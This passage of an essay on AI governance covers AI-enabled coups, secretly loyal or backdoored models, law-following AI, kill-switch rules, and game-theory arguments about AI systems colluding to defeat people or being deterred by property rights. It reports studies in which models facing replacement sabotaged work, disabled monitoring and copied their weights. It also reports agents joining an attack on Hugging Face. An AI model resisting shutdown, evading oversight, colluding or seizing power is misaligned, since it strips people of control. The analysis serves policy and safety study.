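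The same reasoning applies to officials. A president has less reason to cling to power if former presidents live comfortably and have little to fear from their successors. Many people also obey the law because they think it is right, so they value obedience beyond any money it brings them. But the condition depends on people's beliefs, and an overconfident leader may rebel with very little chance of winning.

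### How AI could let a few people escape the law

So far, small groups have rarely been able to defeat a stable democracy because they need too many other people to help them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could change this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Enforcing the law and overthrowing a government both require the cooperation of many people.
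2. Advanced AI could do the work of those people.
3. A few company leaders or officials could control that AI.
4. Those few could then seize power, and nobody would be able to hold them to the law.

Good evidence supports the premise about cooperation. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon left office the following year.

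Some coups have needed very few participants, though. Davidson and colleagues mention one in Gabon with 150 soldiers and one in Ghana in 1981 with only ten. These succeeded because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. A coup leader may therefore need only a small force if he can keep everyone else from acting. AI could also help with that. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, someone who had hacked it could have it tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

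The premise about replacing people concerns AI much more capable than anything that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can operate robots in place of soldiers. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 for 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent copies. Even ten billion copies would need factories and robots before they could replace an army.

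Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people might gain control of such systems:

- Leaders could openly require AI to obey them. During a military crisis, for example, a president might insist that robot soldiers follow his orders, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do if an order was illegal.
- A company's chief executive could secretly make its AI loyal to him. If those systems then designed the next generation, they could pass on the loyalty, until the company sold secretly loyal systems to the army.
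- A small group could keep the best AI for itself. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years of progress in the four months after AI takes over AI research. A lead of four months over competitors could then be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

In early 2025 they thought it would be hard to insert a secret loyalty into a major model without colleagues noticing, because it would take so much technical work. That obstacle would shrink if AI systems replaced the colleagues. But testing for hidden loyalties might also improve, so it isn't clear that someone could conceal one for years.

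The argument also affects the choice between regulation and planning. A single national AI project would end the race between developers and might be more careful. But a coup leader would have fewer people to control, and no equally capable outsiders could check the project's systems. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

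### States that no longer need their people

People could also lose control of their government without a coup. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, develops the comparison with oil states that Irwin and colleagues also use to argue for a token tax. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises a student's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $15,000. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $10,000, the state would get back only $3,000 and would need another reason to fund the schooling.

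*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions could drift away from what people want, even if each replacement seemed sensible at the time. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. For example, a company that earned more by automating could spend some of the money lobbying against limits on automation.

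One reply is that democracies already support many people they don't need as workers. Pensioners receive a large share of public spending because they vote and most people think they deserve it. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. The broader evidence on oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross, whose review Davidson and colleagues cite, concludes that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied a much longer period, found in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian.

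Given these replies, an established democracy seems less likely to abandon its citizens just because they had stopped earning wages. But pensioners' votes count because officials, soldiers and police accept the results of elections. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one leader, the vote would offer much less protection.

Replacing taxes on wages with taxes on AI would not solve this problem. A broad consumption tax would at least keep the government from depending on a few developers, but it would not make the state need people's work.

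### What could keep a small group within the law

Rival companies and states are one protection, because a developer can't easily overpower a country if several others have equally good AI and are willing to help defend it. Rivals also have a strong motive to expose a plot. This protection would weaken if one developer pulled far ahead, but competition between several developers gives each of them a reason to take less care. A government could reduce this conflict by limiting how fast all of them may advance while giving several independent bodies access to the best models.

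Courts are another protection. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later, and he gave the mills back. The ruling worked because Truman and his officials were willing to obey it, since the Court had no soldiers to enforce it. Courts are often slower. Davidson and colleagues note that antitrust cases against powerful companies can take years, while an AI company might gain a decisive advantage in months.

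AI systems could replace officials who might refuse an illegal order. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose designing AI agents to refuse such orders too, which they consider especially important for agents that exercise government power. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for the person they served. An army of law-following agents would be harder to use in a coup than an army that simply followed its commander.

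The system could fail in a constitutional crisis, when the president, Congress and the courts may disagree about what the law is. A leader could also feed the system false information about an emergency, use a more capable AI to find a legal argument that the system would accept, or change the law first. Davidson and colleagues give the example of an AI working as an engineer that follows every legal instruction, and so agrees to insert secret loyalties into the next model because no law forbids it. They would therefore also train AI to refuse that task, require several senior officials to approve major military orders, and have the army buy its AI from more than one developer.

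Outside evaluators would have to check that the systems do refuse. Testing only the finished model may not be enough, since a model with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly until the person it served gave a signal. Evaluators would need to see the training data and the models that a company uses internally. They would also need good AI of their own, and the right to report to Congress and the courts as well as the president. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack let OpenAI rule out some of their questions, and an evaluator who accepted such terms could miss a plot by the company's own leaders.

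Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove these protections before seizing power, but argue that he could not remove all of them alone. For instance, a government cannot rewrite a developer's contract without the developer's consent, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Davidson and colleagues also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Under the condition above, the protections only have to keep a coup's chance of success below the level that would make it worth attempting.

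A coup leader would also have to trust his AI. A commenter on the forum version of the paper *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to take power would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself. If the AI did so in half of all successful coups, and the leader got nothing when it did, success would be worth 50 to him on average instead of 100. A leader who valued obeying the law at 60 would then obey it even if the coup was certain to succeed. But he might not believe the warning, and if he went ahead, everyone else would face the dangers of both a coup and an AI takeover.

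### Abuse of the power to block models

A government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use it against companies it dislikes. The Cato Institute warns that broad power to shut down models would let officials punish developers or censor what their models produce. It cites the Trump administration's recent treatment of Anthropic as evidence that presidents will use such power arbitrarily.

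The Cato Institute would require the government to persuade a judge before shutting down a model, with faster hearings in emergencies. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the law would clearly define catastrophic risk and name the agency responsible. The institute accepts that these protections would slow the response to a real danger. If a model was copying itself to other computers, even a same-day hearing might be too late. Congress could let officials act at once but require them to convince a judge within 48 hours, which would limit the damage from an abuse of that power without delaying the response to a runaway model.

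A clear definition also has drawbacks. Anthropic's draft, which the institute cites as an example, sets its threshold by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. A judge would know how much harm to look for but not how to measure the chance of it. The threshold might also exclude a model that helped an official rig an election or gain control of the army without hurting anyone at first.

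The power to block a model could even help a coup if it restricted only public use. A president could declare a model too dangerous to sell, keep it for his own staff, and so gain the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A law could prevent this by applying the same limits to government use, and by giving Congress and the courts their own experts with access to any model the president's staff could use.

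The Cato Institute also wants federal law to override at least some state AI rules. This conflicts with its wish to restrain the president, because state officials would be among the few able to object if the president and a favoured developer worked together. California's attorney general, for example, was able to sue OpenAI without permission from Washington.

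## AI systems acting together against human interests

A president who plans a coup risks prison, and a company that defies a court risks its bank accounts. AI systems strong enough to defeat the police, the courts and the army would risk neither, so they would obey a law only for as long as that suited them. The argument that taxes and regulation cannot bind such systems has four premises:

1. Some capable AI systems will have aims that conflict with people's.
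2. These systems can act together.
3. Together they could defeat people at a cost they would accept.
4. Keeping the existing legal order is worth less to them than taking control.

If all four hold, neither taxes on AI systems nor rules about their conduct will constrain them, because laws constrain only those who do better by obeying than by trying to overthrow the enforcers.

The argument works only if all four premises are true, so modest doubts about each one compound. If each premise is two-thirds likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 20%. If each is 90% likely, the chance is about 66%.

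### Aims that conflict with people's

Developers don't write an AI system's aims into it directly. They reward it during training for doing what they like, and it acquires whatever aims happened to earn the reward. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing game in which it scored points for hitting balloons along the course. It went round and round a lagoon hitting the same balloons and never finished the race. Another system, trained among monsters, learned to collect shields and kept collecting them in a place with no monsters. (An aim here is only a tendency to bring about some result. The system need not be conscious of it.)

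Neither system was a threat to its makers. The danger comes from systems that can plan, because being switched off or given a different aim would stop them from achieving their current one, which gives them a reason to resist. In two studies from 2024, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with other goals were going to replace them. Some of the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable the monitoring, or copied what they believed were their own weights to another server. Those models were far weaker than the ones developers sell now, and telling a model that it faces replacement encourages this kind of behaviour. The studies still show that a model can resist without being trained specifically to do so.

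Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, is more optimistic about present systems. He thinks the values of most leading models are closer to his own than the average person's are. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, so he has an interest in their success. But he does not expect good behaviour to last without help. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he predicts that the first advanced systems will be easy to align with their makers' intentions, but that later generations will drift away from those intentions as developers copy and modify the systems.

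The premise is hard to reject because it requires only that some capable systems have conflicting aims. That could be true even if every AI did what its developer intended, since two hostile governments might each build one that was faithful to its own side.

### Whether they would side with each other

Copies of one model are the simplest case. Salib and Goldstein think it makes sense to treat a million copies as a single decision-maker if they have the same aims and can coordinate. Different models would need some way to trust one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest several in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI systems might inspect each other's workings for signs of dishonesty, redesign themselves to make this easier, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. People could not safely join in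 building such an AI, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

AI systems also share a reason to be wary of people, who can switch any of them off. Assadi accepts that this could unite them. He argues that if AIs have no rights, AIs against humans becomes an obvious way for sides to form in a conflict, and he notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

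About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which is some evidence that AI systems can cooperate without anyone asking them to, though roughly 500 others in the same test did not join in. The attack also required much less trust than a revolt would, since the agents seem to have sought only information about a test.

Assadi doubts that intelligence would remove the obstacles to cooperation among AI systems. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree if each hides its true strength or if neither can commit to keeping the deal. AI systems might share their weights, but neural networks are hard to understand even with access to the weights. One party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI, and weaker systems might lack the skill to find it. An AI that learned of a plot might also do better by reporting it to people for a reward.

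Suppose ten AI systems must all keep quiet for a plot to stay secret, and each has a 10% chance of giving it away. If they decide independently, the plot has a 35% chance of staying secret. If all ten are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is 90%. A government that used AI systems to watch other AI systems would therefore be safer with models from several developers, although models trained on similar data by similar methods might still make similar choices.

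### The cost of winning

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems by how powerful they are. People can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A high-power system could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and it has nothing to gain from trade with people. A wide range of moderate-power systems falls between these two, and they might win a conflict but would risk a great deal by starting one.

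A simple example shows why both sides might prefer peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side had a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side would then get, on average, 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

The same reasoning is less comforting when the AIs are stronger. If their chance of winning were 90%, war would be worth 72% to them and only 8% to people. A peaceful division would still exist, but the AIs would insist on at least 72%. If they could win with near certainty and destroy almost nothing, a peaceful division could leave people with close to zero.

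For now, people hold most of the advantages over AI systems. Dwarkesh Patel, a writer and podcaster, writes in the first essay of his series *Classical Liberal AGI* that people own the chips and the capital, and can do the physical work that the first advanced systems will struggle with. AI-run companies could in theory build a separate civilisation in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. People's advantage shrinks as robots improve and as people put AI in charge of factories and power stations.

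People could also try to ensure that AIs would lose a lot by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs badly and people much less. A global off switch would also help, even if it worked only some of the time. An AI planning an attack would try to disable such systems first, so they would deter it only if it could not be sure of finding them all.

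### Why each side might attack first

Whether AI systems would prefer living under the law to taking control depends on what they gain from the law, and at present they gain nothing. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system is its developer's property. If a system shares 40% of its developer's goals, the developer has a strong incentive to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police would help if the old system resisted. The developer gets the whole benefit of the replacement, but anyone could be harmed if the old system fought back.

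They model this as a game in which people and the AI each either attack or leave the other alone. Attacks by people include switching the AI off, retraining it and taking total control of it. The table gives the AI's payoffs in arbitrary units, with a row for trade, which current law doesn't protect. People's payoffs mirror the AI's.

| | People attack | People do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
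| AI leaves people alone | 0 | 3,000 |
| AI trades with people under enforceable contracts | 0 | More than 5,000 in the long run |

Without trade, the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. If people attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. People reason the same way, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. The exact figures are invented. The result depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that it is better to attack than to defend.

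Punishing AI systems for attacking would not change this. A system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose, so a fine or a threat of deletion gives it no further reason to behave. Avi-Yonah's tax on harmful AI agents would have the same weakness if an agent did not expect to keep its money.

A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose the law lets people make an AI work for them but forbids them to destroy it, and the AI gets 1,500 of 5,000 units while people get 3,500. The AI would then prefer obedience to mutual attack, which would give it 1,000, and people would prefer using the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. But if the total were 3,999, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so both sides would be in the same position as without the right. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise,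 because people would lose a unit for each unit it received.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the losing side couldn't enforce it, but ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the buyer refused to provide it.

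In the model, each side gains 3 units from each such trade. A successful surprise attack gains the attacker 5,000, but an attacker can win only once, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

This calculation treats a payoff in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later payoffs would generally just require more trades, but if an AI discounts them heavily enough, no number of trades is enough. A payoff of 3 in every future round is worth 5,000 today only if the AI discounts each round by 0.06% or less. If a round lasts a day, that allows a discount of about 20% a year. If it lasts a year, the AI would have to be extraordinarily patient. The risk of being attacked also reduces the value of future trade. If there is a 0.1% chance in each round that people attack and end the game, trade is worth only about 3,000.

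Fear can therefore prevent the arrangement from working even when both sides would gain from it. If an AI expects people to attack, attacking still brings it 1,000 and trading brings it nothing. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to the AI, trading is the better choice only when it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep the peace. If peace is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly to show that people mean to keep the peace. The kill-switch bills before Congress could make an attack either less or more likely. A working switch makes attacking less worthwhile for an AI, but a system that expects officials to use the switch without warning has a reason to attack first.

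Once AIs have bought the resources they want, they will keep trading with people only if human work is worth paying for. Salib and Goldstein think it could still be, even if AIs did every job better than people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would give up $500 by doing them, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its data centres and use all its chips for more valuable work.

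This works only if people don't need the resource that the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would rather do the maintenance itself and, in Salib and Goldstein's phrase, "let humans starve in the dark". They accept that their proposal would fail in that case, and also if an AI became a high-power system.

Rights might even help an AI get that far, by letting it grow rich under legal protection and attack later from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They would also bar AIs from buying weapons or political influence and require them to record how they use their computing. An AI with property to lose would have a reason to obey such rules, and developers could also train it to follow the law for its own sake, as O'Keefe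 and colleagues propose. But an AI that was close to being able to win would have the least reason to obey and the most to gain from secretly breaking the rules.

Companies also need a reason to build AIs that can refuse to work for them. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, suggested this was secretly a proposal to pause AI development, because few companies would pay to train a system that could then demand wages. Assadi replied that companies could keep a share of each AI's earnings, or could train AIs to want to hand over their wages. Filan pointed out that a company able to train AIs to want that could probably make them do whatever it wanted. Assadi agreed that property rights would then add little to human safety, unless later AIs drifted from those aims.

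### Whether robbing people would frighten other AIs

Assadi makes a stronger claim than Salib and Goldstein. He thinks AIs might leave people's property alone even if human work were worthless and people lived entirely on rent and dividends.

Assadi compares people's position to Alaska's. The property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks seized land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

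Assadi imagines a future in which AIs differ widely in ability and newer ones keep overtaking older ones. Suppose the best AIs do 60% of all work and weaker ones do the rest. If the best AIs robbed humans for being useless, the weaker ones would realise that they too would be useless one day. They might go on strike, demand higher wages or destroy their own data centres to leave nothing worth stealing. The best AIs could survive this but might lose more than they had gained from robbing humans.

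Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect one another's property and ignore people's. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob his neighbours. Humans did not respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, of people from other cultures. Two AIs could agree never to take from each other without accepting that slower and weaker creatures own most of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a society of AIs may never form, because one system might dominate the others before they could compete with it.

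Assadi responds to the comparison with animals by arguing that people, unlike animals, can understand a bargain. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for wages if anyone could explain wages to them. An ice cream seller on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon manages its business, but Amazon doesn't seize the ice cream, because the seller and Amazon belong to the same system of property.

Filan replied that pigs understand enough to not want to die, and people eat them anyway. By Assadi's reasoning, people should spare pigs to set a good example for the AIs that may one day have power over people. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. But as Filan pointed out, most people who do worry about AI still eat meat. This suggests that the fear of someday being treated the same way is a weak motive compared with an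 immediate benefit.

The historical record on conquered peoples is mixed. Assadi notes that British rulers in India did not confiscate all property, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He regards Tasmania as the clearest counterexample, where British settlers killed or removed nearly all of the inhabitants, who had far simpler technology and no central authority to bargain with. He concludes that people would be in most danger from a powerful society of AIs that appeared suddenly. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by software alone at 5 to 10%. Tom Davidson, whose estimates of faster AI progress also underlie the argument about coups, has considered such an explosion much more likely.

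Assadi's argument assumes that if some AIs rob humans, other AIs will conclude that nobody's property is safe. They could just as easily conclude only that humans' property is unsafe. The broader conclusion is more plausible if AIs and humans own things together, for example as shareholders in the same companies, because taking the humans' shares would then mean tampering with the records that also protect the AIs' shares. It is less plausible if AIs can inspect one another and see that the robbers don't intend to rob other AIs.

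### A 20% tax in year one and year fifty

Suppose AI systems earn $100 trillion a year, nearly all the world's income, and governments take 20% of it to support 8 billion people who produce nothing. Each person receives $2,500 a year. If AI has made the economy ten times larger, each receives $25,000.

Patel compares such a tax to what American workers already pay to support old people. Someone with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20% of it, much of which goes to strangers. Few would do this out of kindness, but paying is easier than breaking the law or moving abroad. If the rate were 99%, or if the law banned them from working, many might leave, and Patel doesn't want to put AIs in that position.

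In the first year after AIs take over most jobs, his comparison works quite well. People still own the data centres and run the power stations, and a government can collect the tax from human-run companies before an AI receives any money. An AI that stopped cooperating with people would have to compete with other AIs that had access to all of these resources.

By year fifty, AIs might run the power stations, the companies and much of the government. The table shows how the tax changes as the AIs grow stronger, assuming that their income is 100 and that a revolt would destroy 5 if it succeeded and leave them with nothing if it failed.

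| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Value of revolting | Highest tax that AIs would rather pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 81% |
| 60% | 57 | 43% |
| 84% | 80 | 20% |
| 99% | 94 | 6% |

At 99%, a 20% tax would last only if revolting made the rebels lose about another 14, for example through strikes by weaker AIs that feared they would be next. The true figure would be higher, because successful rebels could also take whatever people owned.

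AIs would probably not need to revolt, though. A reader who commented on Patel's essay pointed out that AIs could change the system legally, for instance through lawsuits, and that groups that lost their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, have rarely kept their political power. Pensioners can vote and live among relatives who care about them, and most workers expect to be old one day. AIs may expect to become obsolete, but they could set up a pension scheme that covers obsolete AIs and excludes people.

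A lawful repeal would also avoid the alarm that Assadi relies on, because ending a tax takes nobody's property. AIs that hoped to keep more of their earnings might even welcome it. His argument therefore gives people more reason to expect to keep their land and shares than to expect AIs to keep paying a tax. By the same reasoning, shares that people own themselves might outlast payments funded by AI taxes. A public wealth fund would fall somewhere in between, because whoever controlled the government could change how the fund used its money.

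Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect either to last. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey decisions the mice make by running over a board. Nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end, but few people would expect the mice to still be in charge fifty years later. Unlike the mice, people can write the first laws, choose how to train the first AIs and notice when things start to go wrong, but they have to use these advantages early.

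If AIs could easily defeat humans in year fifty, whether they kept paying the tax would probably depend on whether they cared about people. Patel calls it naive to rely on every future AI loving humanity enough to give up its surplus, and prefers rewards and penalties. But penalties deter AIs less as they become stronger, and people have less and less to offer them as rewards. His incentives might keep the peace for decades, which would be valuable if people used the time to learn how to give AI systems lasting aims.

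### Rules for developers, made beforehand

The points above concern rules for AI systems that could already win a conflict with humans. By contrast, a rule about what a developer may train, how it must test a model or how long it must wait applies to managers and engineers, who can lose their money, careers and liberty for breaking it. No AI system has to agree to such a rule, because the dangerous system does not yet exist.

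The same rule can bind at one stage and fail at another:

| Stage | Who has to obey | What enforcement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer | Fines, prison, control of chips and electricity |
| Trained, but too weak to win | The developer, which must contain the system | The same penalties, plus isolation and shutdown |
| Able to win | The AI system | Whether obeying serves the system better than taking over |

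Most of the case for safety regulation therefore holds despite the objection. A licensing authority or planning body that can refuse a training run doesn't have to be stronger than the system the run would have produced. A corrective tax paid before training is just as enforceable. A token tax can also be enforced on the developer as long as people run the company, although it does little to discourage dangerous training.

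Salib and Goldstein agree that it might be wise to ban the creation of such systems until developers know how to make them safe. They doubt that a ban is feasible, because of political obstacles and rivalry between countries, so they ask what could be done if it fails. A government could combine the two approaches by restricting what developers train and also preparing contracts and property rights for any system that gets past the restrictions.

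Early rules don't help against a developer, such as a government's own military laboratory, that trains a dangerous system in secret. The attack on Hugging Face was detected late, and if a more capable system were detected that late, it might already be too strong to stop. Even a system too weak to win could persuade an employee to help it, or copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control.

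Such rules also do not bind developers in countries that have not adopted them. Patel warns that if large democracies make AI too difficult to deploy, growth could move to a country with minimal taxes and no monitoring of AI. A single such country could produce the systems the rules were meant to prevent.

Prevention also has to keep working. If a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in fifty years. Halving the yearly risk would reduce that to 39%.
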